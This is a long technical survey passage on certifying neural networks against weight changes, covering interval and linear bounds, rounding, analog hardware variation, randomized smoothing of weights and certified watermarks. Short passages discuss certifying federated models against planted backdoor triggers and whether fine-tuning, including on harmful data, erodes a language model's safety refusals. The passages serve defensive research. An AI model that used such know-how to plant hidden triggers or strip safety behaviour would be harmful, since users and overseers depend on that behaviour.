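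Wicker and colleagues describe a repair for the last layer that folds the specification into it. They subtract the two rows of output weights first and then multiply by the hidden units, instead of bounding the two scores and subtracting the limits. Here the weights differ by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and multiplying by h gives the correct interval of 0.5 to 1.5. The method also works when the output weights vary. If each can move by ε, their difference lies between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε, so the margin stays positive for any ε below 0.25. Without folding, the lower limit is already negative at ε = 0.

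Folding corrects only the last layer. In a wide network, every hidden unit in an earlier layer feeds hundreds of units in the next one, and IBP allows the hidden unit to have a different value in each of their bounds. IBP computes each layer's limits using only the limits of the layer before, which makes it fast but discards every relationship between units. Linear relaxation keeps some of these relationships by bounding each unit with linear functions, but it requires more computation.

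The same problem arises when the input varies. In the six-weight network, let each input move by up to δ while the weights stay fixed. As long as both hidden units are positive, the output equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and its lowest value is 0.5 − 2δ. IBP gives 0.5 − 3δ, because it lets the second input be low for one hidden unit and high for the other. It therefore certifies input changes only up to 1/6, although the property holds up to 1/4. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines tightness as the ratio of the exact interval's radius to the radius that IBP computes. Tightness is 2/3 here and 1/3 in the example with two outputs. A ratio of 1 means IBP is exact, and a ratio near 0 means its bounds are almost useless.

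A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image. Suppose a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies an input of 3 at one position and an input of 2 at another, and the next layer subtracts the second product from the first. The difference equals the weight, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. IBP computes bounds of 2.7 to 3.3 for the first product and 1.8 to 2.2 for the second, which give 0.5 to 1.5 for the difference.

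### Growth with depth

These errors compound from layer to layer. If every incoming value has radius ρ and the weights are fixed, a unit's new radius is ρ times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights (*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training*, 2019). Suppose each layer has 256 units and its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/16, which keeps the layer's outputs about as large as its inputs. The average absolute value of a weight is then about 0.05, so each layer multiplies the radius by about 256 × 0.05, or 13, and three layers multiply it by about 2,000.

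An actual change in the inputs doesn't grow like this. One unit moves by 13ρ only if all 256 incoming values shift by ρ, each in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. Those same shifts largely cancel out in the other units, which have different weights. IBP, however, computes the next layer's bounds as if all 256 units could be at their extremes together.

A rotation shows the effect without any randomness. Consider a square of points whose two coordinates each range from −1 to 1. Turning it by 45 degrees puts its corners on the axes, about 1.41 from the origin, so an upright box around it must be 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the next layer turns that box by another 45 degrees, the new box is twice as wide as the original square, although the square itself has made only a quarter turn and would fit exactly in a box of its original width. After eight such layers,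 the square is back in its starting position, but IBP's box is 16 times too wide.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and shows that it makes the bounds widen exponentially with depth, even in linear networks whose layers preserve the length of every vector. With three such layers of 256 units, the exact radius grows by a factor of about 13, because the three layers together are equivalent to a single length-preserving layer. IBP multiplies the radius by about 2,000, so its interval is about 160 times too wide.

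ReLU can reduce this growth but never increase it. A unit whose input interval has a negative upper limit always outputs zero, so it adds no uncertainty to the next layer. If half the units in each layer stay at zero, the factor per layer falls from about 13 to about 6.4, and three layers multiply the radius by about 260. Fewer units stay at zero as the intervals widen, so the benefit shrinks in later layers.

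Experiments by Wicker and colleagues show that the method handles much smaller input changes in deeper networks. On images of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by 0.025 with one hidden layer but by only 0.001 with two. At 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety for a two-layer network with 512 units per layer was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks, so IBP can be accurate when the intervals are narrow. Their longer study, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, varied width and depth and found that the gap between the input changes they could prove safe and those they could prove unsafe widened as the networks grew.

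The same study shows that training also affects how many images can be certified. On a two-class set of traffic signs, ordinary training gave a convolutional network 98% accuracy, but the researchers couldn't certify any of the images they tested. A training method that takes the worst-case bounds into account let them certify 53.8% of 250 images, but accuracy fell to 72%.

### Why early layers get the narrowest boxes

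When the weights vary, every layer adds uncertainty, which each later layer multiplies. In the six-weight network, if the hidden weights have half-width r₁ and the output weights r₂, the lower limit becomes 0.5 − 6r₁ − 3.5r₂. The property holds up to r₂ = 1/7 if only the output weights vary, and up to r₁ = 1/12 if only the hidden weights vary.

In a deeper and wider network, the difference is far greater. Take four weight layers with 256 incoming values each, an average incoming value of size 1, and the same random weights as before. If a layer's weights have half-width r, they add about 256r to the radius of its output. Suppose the specification tolerates a total radius of 1 at the end, and the developer gives each layer an equal share of 0.25. Ignoring the small third term of the formula and any help from ReLU, the half-widths are:

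| Weight layer | Factor from later layers | Half-width | Share of a typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 2,000 | 0.0000005 | less than 0.001% |
| Second | about 160 | 0.000006 | about 0.01% |
| Third | about 13 | 0.00008 | about 0.1% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.001 | about 1.6% |

A box with the same half-width for every weight would be narrower than the table's in most layers. The first layer's uncertainty dominates the total, which limits every weight to a half-width of about 0.0000017. That is three or four times the first layer's half-width in the table, but less than 1/500 of the last layer's. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead let an optimizer choose a separate width for each weight. They expect it to leave wider intervals in later layers, and they warn that the early layers of a deep enough network may become effectively frozen.

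Much of this imbalance comes from the bounds, not the networks. In a linear network with length-preserving layers, moving only the first layer's weights can change an output about 13 times as much as moving only the last layer's weights by the same amount, however many layers lie between them. With four layers, the ratio under IBP's bounds is about 2,000. IBP would therefore fail to certify many harmless changes to early layers.

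Loose bounds also make the search for a region unstable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the numerical trouble in the earlier interval method by Wołczyk and colleagues to loose bounds, noting that the learning rates in that paper's appendix range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. In their own experiments with ResNet18, a larger image model, they train the whole network on the first task but certify and update only the final classifier. The frozen layers before it have fixed outputs, so they add no radius for the classifier to multiply.

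## Tighter bounds than intervals give

Methods with tighter bounds than IBP bound each unit above and below by linear functions of the quantities that vary. Researchers developed most of these methods for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs, so certifying a region of weights takes an extra step.

### Products of two unknowns

The extra step handles the products that Wurm identified as the source of the difficulty, in which an unknown weight multiplies an unknown incoming value. If the weights were fixed and there were no activation functions, the output would be a linear function of the input, and we could find its minimum over a box by setting each input to whichever of its limits makes the output lower. When the weights vary and the input is fixed, only the first layer's outputs can be minimized this easily.

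The smallest example is a linear network with two layers and one weight in each, a and b. With an input of 1, its output is ab. Suppose the specification requires an output of at least 1. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 0. The set of safe weights is therefore not convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones.

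Finding the worst case is also harder. If a ranges from −1 to 2 and b from −1 to 3, the lowest output is −3, at (−1, 3). At (2, −1) the output is −2, and every small move inside the box raises it, so a search that only moves downhill can stop there and miss the true minimum. This can't happen if only one of the two layers varies, because the other factor is then a constant, which is why several methods treat one layer at a time.

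### Linear bounds on a product

The standard remedy is to trap each product between linear functions called McCormick envelopes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification program, give the four bounds. Let w lie between w₋ and w₊, and z between z₋ and z₊:

- wz ≥ z₋w + w₋z − w₋z₋
- wz ≥ z₊w + w₊z − w₊z₊
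- wz ≤ z₋w + w₊z − w₊z₋
- wz ≤ z₊w + w₋z − w₋z₊

The top bound holds because w − w₋ and z − z₋ are both nonnegative, so their product is too, and expanding that product gives the bound. The others follow in the same way.

For w between 1 and 3 and z between 2 and 4, the lower bounds on wz are 2w + z − 2 and 4w + 3z − 12. At the center, where w = 2 and z = 3, both give 5, while the true product is 6. The higher of the two bounds is at most 1 below the true product anywhere in this box. In general, the largest error is the product of the two radii, so halving both radii cuts it to a quarter.

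ReLU units also get linear bounds. If a unit's sum s can't change sign, ReLU is exactly linear over its range. If s ranges from −1 to 3, the upper bound is the line 0.75(s + 1), which meets ReLU at both ends, and the lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3 because the weights before it vary. It feeds two units in the next layer, bh and ch, with b between 0.9 and 1.1 and c between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is bh − ch. IBP computes a lower limit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.9, so it can't prove that the output is positive. The linear bounds are bh ≥ b + 0.9h − 0.9 and ch ≤ c + 0.6h − 0.6. Subtracting them gives:

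bh − ch ≥ b − c + 0.3h − 0.3

With b = 0.9, c = 0.6 and h = 1, the right-hand side is 0.3, which is the true minimum. The two uses of h partly cancel before the calculation replaces h with a number. Folding the specification into the last layer wouldn't help here, because the varying weights b and c are in a hidden layer.

The choice of bounds matters because using the other lower bound for bh and the other upper bound for ch gives −0.5, which is sound but useless. Li and colleagues note that any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds, so a program can search for the best mixture.

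The calculation for a whole network starts at the margin and works backward. It replaces each ReLU and each product with a linear bound until only the weights remain, then sets each weight to its worse limit. These linear bounds require limits on every hidden unit in advance, and tighter limits give a tighter final result.

### One varying layer, then several

Weng and colleagues start with the case in which the weights of one layer vary. All the values entering that layer are then known exactly, so the method needs linear bounds only for the later ReLUs. Suppose the layer has incoming values z₁, …, zₙ and the linear lower bound on a class's score has slope aᵣ for the layer's r-th unit. For a half-width of ε, the score is at least:

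(the linear bound at the original weights) − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

Increasing ε can only lower this bound, so they find the largest certifiable half-width by bisection, repeatedly testing a value between the largest that passed and the smallest that failed.

When two layers vary, they use linear bounds up to the second varying layer and intervals after that. This avoids the product problem but gives up the extra accuracy at that point. Their published formula for the lower limit in this step adds a term that it should subtract. If the incoming values are fixed, this lower limit can exceed the network's actual output. An implementation should use the ordinary interval formula instead.

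Their method also bounds each class's score separately and compares the bounds. In the earlier example with outputs h and 0.5h, this comparison fails even though the margin is always positive. Bounding the margin as a single output would fix this.

Their experiments cover fully connected networks of up to ten layers. For ten-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they compared the certified half-widths with the largest weight change made by an attack that misclassifies chosen images:

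| Varying layer | Certified half-width, MNIST | Attack, MNIST | Certified half-width, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

On MNIST, the certified half-width shrinks by a factor of 12 to 28 with each step away from the output. IBP's bounds gave a factor of about 13 for random weights, which is within this range, so using one linear bound per ReLU didn't prevent the growth with depth.

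Weng and colleagues attribute the decline in certified half-width to looser approximations over more layers, but they also infer from the attack figures that earlier layers are more fragile. Between layers 10 and 7 on MNIST, the attack's weight changes shrink by less than half, while the certified half-width shrinks about 4,000-fold. Greater fragility therefore probably explains only a small part of the decline. The comparison is inconclusive because the attack must also preserve the other images' classifications, so it doesn't find the smallest harmful change.

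### Weights as inputs to a general graph

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, present auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that applies linear bounds to any network written as a graph of basic operations. Weights enter this graph the same way the network's inputs do, so a user can let either or both vary. When two varying quantities are multiplied, the library uses linear bounds on their product.

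The cost depends on the order of the calculation. Take a fully connected network with 64, 64 and 10 units in its three layers, which has about 55,000 weights if the inputs are 28 × 28 pixel images:

- Working forward, every unit carries one coefficient for each varying weight, so about 55,000 coefficients per unit.
- Working backward throughout, the program needs a separate pass for each of the 128 hidden units and then one for each output.
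- With IBP for the hidden units and a backward pass only for the outputs, it needs ten backward passes, each about as expensive as computing a gradient.
- If the training loss is itself the output, the last step needs only one backward pass.

The fastest option starts from IBP's limits for the hidden units, so its linear bounds get looser when those limits are wide.

Xu and colleagues trained a network of this size for a provably flat loss, meaning one that stays low for all nearby weights. They minimized a proven upper bound on the loss over a ball, which contains every weight vector within a given straight-line distance of the current weights, rather than the loss at the current weights alone. They trained on 1% or 10% of MNIST and of a similar set of clothing images, and tested on the full test sets. Accuracy tended to be higher than with ordinary training, especially with very large batches.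 They caution that side effects of the new objective may explain the improvement.

A bound on the loss can also certify accuracy. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When a network misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the average loss on a set of examples is below 0.069 throughout the ball, every network in the ball classifies more than 90% of them correctly.

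### Bounds from the size of the weights

Another bound takes much less computation because it needs only a few sums of weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives it layer by layer. If each weight in one layer changes by at most ε, each unit in that layer changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest change by at most its largest row sum, where a row sum is the total of the absolute weights entering one unit. The final step multiplies by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights.

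For the hidden weights of the six-weight network, this gives ε × 3 × 2 = 6ε, which is exact. In deeper networks the bound is looser, because it keeps one number for each layer, while IBP keeps limits for each unit. The bound is never tighter than IBP with the specification folded into the last layer.

Their bound for changes in all layers at once needs a correction before it can serve as a certificate. It adds one such term per layer and estimates the largest possible incoming values by raising every weight to its upper limit (in the first layer, the direction depends on the input's sign). With negative weights, this doesn't produce the largest values. In the six-weight network, suppose a unit in a further layer subtracts the second hidden unit from the first, so its value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Raising every first-layer weight by ε adds 3ε to both hidden units and leaves the difference at 0.5.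 But raising the first unit's weights by ε and lowering the second's by ε makes the difference 0.5 + 6ε. The published bound can therefore understate how far the margin may fall. Replacing the estimated values with IBP's upper limits makes the bound sound.

Tsai and colleagues mainly use their bound as a training penalty, which can be useful even if it isn't sound. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with about 111,000 weights and attacked its weights with 200 steps of gradient search. Over the range of attack sizes they tried, the area under the accuracy curve was about twice that of an ordinary network. After rounding to 2 bits, the network's accuracy fell a third as much as the ordinary network's. These results come from attacks and tests, so they don't certify any region.

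### Rounding, a change of known size

Rounding weights suits certification because the developer knows the largest possible change in advance. Rounding to 8 bits on the range from −1 to 1 uses 256 levels spaced 2/255 apart, so no weight moves by more than 1/255, or about 0.004. The proof only has to cover weight changes up to that size.

If the weights of the ten-layer MNIST network filled this range, Weng and colleagues' certified half-widths would allow 7-bit rounding of the last layer alone. Layer 9 would need 12 bits and layer 7 would need 19, so the certificate would permit very little compression of the earlier layers.

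Weng and colleagues use their certified half-widths to guide the rounding of weights. They compute a half-width for each layer on each of 100 training images, take each layer's median, and choose rounded weights within that distance of the originals. For an eight-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, this improved test accuracy by about 10% over rounding without the limits. For a six-layer network rounded to 6 bits, accuracy was 83.4% when the limit was the smallest half-width among the images, 83% when it was the largest, and 76.1% when it was ten times the largest.

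However, the rounded network has no certificate. A limit set at the median half-width exceeds the certified half-width for about half of the images. The half-widths also come from varying one layer at a time, while rounding changes every layer. In the six-weight network, the hidden weights alone can move by up to 1/12 and the output weights alone by up to 1/7, but if both move that far, the output can fall to −0.5.

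*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification toolbox that includes ModelStar, a newer method that gives tighter results when the weights of one layer vary. ModelStar represents the possible values in a layer as a star set, which resembles a zonotope except that its coefficients must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The list can include several lower bounds for each ReLU, while Weng and colleagues keep one. When the input is fixed and only one layer varies, ModelStar computes the set of that layer's possible outputs exactly and starts approximating at the next ReLU. When several layers vary, it uses sound approximations for those layers too.

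Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on an MNIST network with five hidden layers and about 1.6 million weights, varying one layer at a time. They allowed each weight to move by up to 0.2% of its layer's weight range, which corresponds to 8-bit rounding. For layer fc_4, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 images, while Weng and colleagues' method certified 13. The uncertified images might also be safe, since neither method found a failure for them. Part of the gap may arise because Weng and colleagues' method treats each class's score separately.

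The extra accuracy requires solving linear programs that grow with the number and width of the varying layers. ModelStar currently handles varying weights in fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, and the toolbox doesn't support attention. It also doesn't model the rounded arithmetic that low-precision hardware performs, so its certificate covers rounded weights but not errors in the calculations that use them.

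After a developer rounds a network, its weights are known, so the developer can verify that one network and avoid the looser bounds of covering a whole region of weights. A region certificate is more useful before the developer has chosen a rounding scheme.

### Hardware variation

Variation between chips is a stronger reason to certify a region, because nobody knows each chip's exact weights in advance. In analog hardware, the weights are physical properties of a circuit, so they vary with manufacturing. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) found that two transistor parameters account for most of this variation in their circuit. They model each weight as a polynomial in those two parameters, plus a small term for everything else.

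Because the same few parameters determine all the weights, the region is much smaller than a box. Suppose a weight a = 2 + φ in one layer and a weight b = 2 − φ in the next depend on the same parameter φ, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is 4 − φ², which lies between 3 and 4, but IBP bounds it between 1 and 9. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues keep such expressions by using polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients can be multiplied together and raised to powers, but they still approximate each ReLU.

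They tested four small networks, the largest of which had one 7 × 7 convolutional filter, a layer of 64 units and 10 outputs. For that network, 1,000 circuit simulations took more than 23 hours per input, while the proof took 3.4 seconds. Fitting the polynomials takes another 12 minutes, but only once for each circuit design. They reported how many test inputs were certified when the parameters could vary by one, two or three standard deviations:

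| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 1 SD | Certified, 2 SD | Certified, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris species | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude from the results at two standard deviations that about 95% of the manufactured circuits would be usable. That is reasonable for the breast cancer network, but the convolutional network loses 29 percentage points. Also, if the two parameters vary independently, both are within two standard deviations in only about 91% of circuits.

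The proof covers only the polynomial model of the circuit. At three standard deviations, the computed sets contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. The networks are small because the variation itself becomes too large for useful predictions in larger ones.

Weight changes from fine-tuning don't usually have a few known causes, so the method doesn't transfer directly. It could in principle suit low-rank updates. When both thin matrices of a LoRA update vary, each weight change is a sum of products of their entries, which a polynomial zonotope can represent exactly. But a rank-8 update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 16,000 varying entries, compared with three varying quantities in the circuit model.

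### Splitting the region

Another way to tighten a bound is to split the region and bound the output on each part separately. In the example with output bh − ch, IBP can't prove that the output is positive when h ranges from 1 to 3. But if we split that range at 1.4, 2 and 2.9, IBP gives a lower limit of at least 0.06 on all four parts, so the output is positive over the whole range.

This approach is called branch-and-bound. Li and colleagues describe a program that splits the box of possible inputs into tens of thousands of parts and bounds many of them at once on a graphics processor. It usually splits the range of the input for which that range, multiplied by the input's slope in the linear bound, is largest. They describe it with fixed weights.

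The computation needed to split a box of weights directly grows quickly with the number of weights. Halving the range of each of 20 weights produces about a million parts, and even a small layer has thousands of weights. Two methods avoid this problem when only a few weights or a few layers vary.

When the input is fixed and the weights of only one fully connected layer vary, each within an interval, the layer's units vary independently because each weight affects only one unit. Their possible values before the activation therefore fill a box exactly. An ordinary verifier can take that box as its input and check the rest of the network. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 units, this replaces 65,536 varying weights with 256 varying values. Given enough time, branch-and-bound or a mixed-integer solver, which handles each ReLU as a choice between on and off, can then decide exactly whether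 the property holds. A convolutional layer reuses its weights, so a box around its outputs is sound but not exact.

Exact methods are also practical when an attack changes only a few weights. The bit-flip tool by Zhang and colleagues has an exact second stage for this case.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many layers vary and how the weights may change.

| Method | Region shape | Exactness | Cost | When to choose it |
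|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Box with a width per weight | Exact only in special cases | At most about four network runs per example | Many layers vary, or a search needs thousands of bounds |
| Linear bounds for one layer (Weng and colleagues) | Box with one half-width per layer | Approximates ReLUs, and uses intervals after a second varying layer | A backward pass for every later unit, repeated for each half-width tested | One layer near the output varies |
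| Linear bounds on a graph (Xu and colleagues) | Ball or box over any chosen weights | Approximates ReLUs and products | From one IBP run and one backward pass upward | The network has an unusual structure, or the bound is part of training |
| Weight sums (Tsai and colleagues) | Box with one half-width per layer | Never tighter than IBP with a folded specification | A few sums of weights | A training penalty or a quick estimate |
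| Star sets (Tumlin and colleagues) | Box with a width per weight | Exact through one varying layer, approximate afterward | Linear programs that grow with the layer's width | One layer of moderate width varies, as when testing a rounding scheme |
| Polynomial zonotopes (Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues) | Curved set driven by a few shared quantities | Keeps products of shared quantities, approximates ReLUs | Seconds for small networks | A few known causes change all the weights |
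| Ordinary verifier with splitting | Box over one fully connected layer | Exact if it finishes | Can grow exponentially | A few important inputs remain unproven |

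## Certificates from random noise on the weights

Interval and linear bounds propagate uncertainty through a network layer by layer, so they loosen with depth and depend on the architecture. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the weights many times and derives a guarantee from the noisy copies' measured performance alone.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for noise on inputs such as images. The mathematics is the same for weights. Each weight receives its own random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score can be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as accuracy on a fixed list of questions, and p is the average score over noisy copies of θ. If an update moves the weights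 to θ′, at a Euclidean (straight-line) distance r, the average over noisy copies of θ′ is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the average score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

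### Why the bound holds

Suppose each weight vector either succeeds (score 1) or fails (score 0), and we know only that a share p of the noisy copies of θ succeed. We want to find the arrangement of successes and failures that lowers the success rate most when the center of the noise moves from θ to θ′. The move makes weight vectors in its direction more likely and those in the opposite direction less likely. The worst arrangement therefore puts every failure as far as possible in the direction of the move, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separating failures from successes.

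In this arrangement, only the noise component along the move matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A share p of the copies falls short of the boundary, so it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from θ. The move brings the center closer to the boundary by r, leaving a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. Dividing this distance by σ and applying Φ gives the bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.0233 from θ. After a shift of 0.0104 toward the boundary, the remaining distance is 0.0129, or about 1.28σ, and 90% of the noisy copies still succeed. The average therefore stays above 0.9 for any shift up to about 0.0104. A simpler bound, which limits the drop in the average to about 0.4r/σ for a shift of size r, would guarantee only 0.57 at that distance.

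*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) extends the argument to fractional scores by treating a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of success.

The bound is exact for the earlier neuron with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1). Its output is positive on one side of the line w₁ + w₂ = 0, which is about 0.71 from the trained weights. With σ = 0.2, p is about 0.9998, and the formula guarantees that most noisy copies still give a positive output if the weights move by less than 0.71. Cohen and colleagues proved that no better guarantee can follow from p alone, because for any longer move, some network with the same p fails.

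### Estimating p

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so developers estimate it by sampling. In each trial, they draw fresh noise, add it to the weights, and score the noisy copy on one randomly chosen question. They then use the number of successes to calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound, a lower limit on p at a chosen confidence level. For example, if all 459 of 459 trials succeed, p is at least 0.99 with 99% confidence.

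*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure for noise on inputs, which uses a small first sample to find the most common answer and a larger one to bound its probability. A developer who has already written the specification can skip the first sample.

The trials must be independent. Asking one noisy copy 100 questions doesn't give 100 independent trials, because a bad copy may fail all of them.

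The certified radius is the distance within which the majority answer can't change, and certifying a larger radius takes many more samples. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the certified radius would be only about 2.5σ, even if no copy failed.

*RRISE* (2026) puts the compute needed to certify 50,000 images against input noise at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 samples per image. A certificate for a network's average score on a benchmark needs only one such set of samples, and it covers every later update within the radius. But each sample takes more compute, because noise on the weights requires a separate copy of the weights for each draw, while one network can process many noisy images at once.

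### How far the certificate reaches

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends only on p, σ and r, not on the number of weights or the architecture. This lets it cover networks with attention, which many of the deterministic tools can't handle.

The more weights a network has, the smaller the certificate is compared with the noise. With a billion weights and σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 316. The certified shift of 0.0104 is about 30,000 times shorter, and spread equally over all the weights, it would move each one by only about 0.0000003. So a network can tolerate very long random changes to its weights and still have a tiny certificate.

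This gap arises because random changes to the weights mostly cancel, not because the proof is flawed. In the earlier neuron with 10,000 inputs, Gaussian noise has to be about 100 times as long as a move in the worst direction to shift the output by the same amount.

Limiting the update to fewer weights allows a larger certified distance if the network tolerates noise of the same total length on those weights. With noise on 100,000 weights instead of a billion, σ and the certified distance could both be 100 times larger, but the update could change only those weights.

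### The average and the deployed network

The certificate covers the average over noisy copies of θ′, not θ′ itself. In principle, θ′ could score 0 while nearly all its noisy copies score 1, since a random draw has no chance of landing exactly on θ′. *Position* (2025) describes the same distinction for input noise, where the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier built from the model.

A developer who wants the guarantee to apply to a product has to deploy the noise as well. There are several ways to do this:

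- Run many noisy copies on every query and let them vote. This works for a classifier, but 100 copies cost about 100 times as much to run. Language models are harder because the copies may word the same answer differently. When Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and asked for help with hacking a government database, the copies all refused but in different words.
- Draw one new noisy copy for each query, as Chen and colleagues propose. If the guaranteed average is 0.9, a randomly chosen question then has at least a 90% chance of a correct answer.
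- Draw one noisy copy and keep it. This costs no more to run than the original network, but the draw may be a bad one. An average of at least 0.9 means that at most 20% of draws can score 0.5 or less.

For the last option, Chen and colleagues prove that a single draw is unlikely to fall far below the average if there is a limit on how fast the score changes with the weights. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong has no such limit, because its score jumps when an answer flips. Chen and colleagues also report that in practice a single draw performs about as well as many draws.

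*CRFL* (2021) applied smoothed weights to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. It aimed to certify that a small enough hidden trigger planted by a malicious participant can't change the model's predictions. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server limits the length of the weight vector and adds Gaussian noise to it during training, then makes its final predictions from the smoothed model.

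### Certified watermarks

Watermarking doesn't require deploying noisy copies, because only the person checking for a copied network needs them. The owner trains a network to give unusual labels to a set of trigger images, such as photographs with text printed over them. An independently trained network is unlikely to give the same labels, so high accuracy on the trigger set suggests that someone copied the model.

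In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers to keep their trigger-set accuracy under weight noise of up to σ = 1. To check a suspect network, the watermark's owner adds noise to its weights many times and takes the median trigger-set accuracy. This requires access to those weights.

The same formula gives a bound on the median. If 84% of noisy copies reach a certain accuracy when σ = 1, then at least half still reach it after any weight change of length up to 1, since Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.84) − 1) is about 0.5. These percentages are estimates from 10,000 samples. The last row of the table shows a separate test that used gradient search to find weight changes that damage an ordinary task.

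| Length of weight change | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified trigger accuracy, MNIST, σ = 1 | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| Certified trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy after gradient search | 82.5% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 56.1% |

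More noise gave a larger certificate but lowered ordinary accuracy, which was 89.3% for a watermark trained without noise, 86.0% at σ = 1, and 84.2% at σ = 1.2.

At a distance of 1.8, the search reduced ordinary accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a certificate beyond 1.8 would be meaningless. But a thief who fine-tunes the network can move the weights much further and keep a useful model, because the 1.8 limit applies only to the worst direction. One epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data) moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would leave the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch.

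The watermark often lasted much longer than its certificate. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the low learning rate, the median trigger accuracy under noise was still 100%, while the same network without noise scored 9.4%. An ordinary watermark scored 17.2%. So the smoothed score can be perfect even when the network without noise has lost almost all of the watermark. Conversely, an attack that trained the network to imitate its own original answers, with a penalty on the weights, reduced the median to 0% but left the network without noise at 27%.

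### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues apply the bound to the safety of language models after fine-tuning. They call the range of random noise that leaves a model's scores nearly unchanged a basin. Using 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, they estimate that Qwen2.5-7B has an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench under noise with σ = 0.003. The bound then guarantees an average of at least 0.61 after the weights shift by 0.003, and at least 0.5 after they shift by 0.0038.

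However, the listed guaranteed radius is 0.01, where the formula gives only about 0.02 for the average score. Keeping the average above one half at that radius would require p to be at least 0.9996.

The noise scale is also uncertain, because different parts of the paper give 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The paper's raw scores fit the smallest value best. The safety score stays perfect only up to a scale of 0.001, and the coding score falls from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Even σ = 0.03 would keep the average score above one half only for weight changes up to a distance of 0.038, and the shortest fine-tuning run in the paper moved the weights by 0.071.

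They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning ends outside the guaranteed region. They argue that it is still safe by conjecturing that fine-tuning meant to improve a model does no more harm than random noise. The noise at σ = 0.003 has a length of about 251, so if they are right, a model could move a long way without losing its abilities. Distance alone can't establish this, since the run on harmful data moved the weights by 0.071 in a direction that destroys the safety score.

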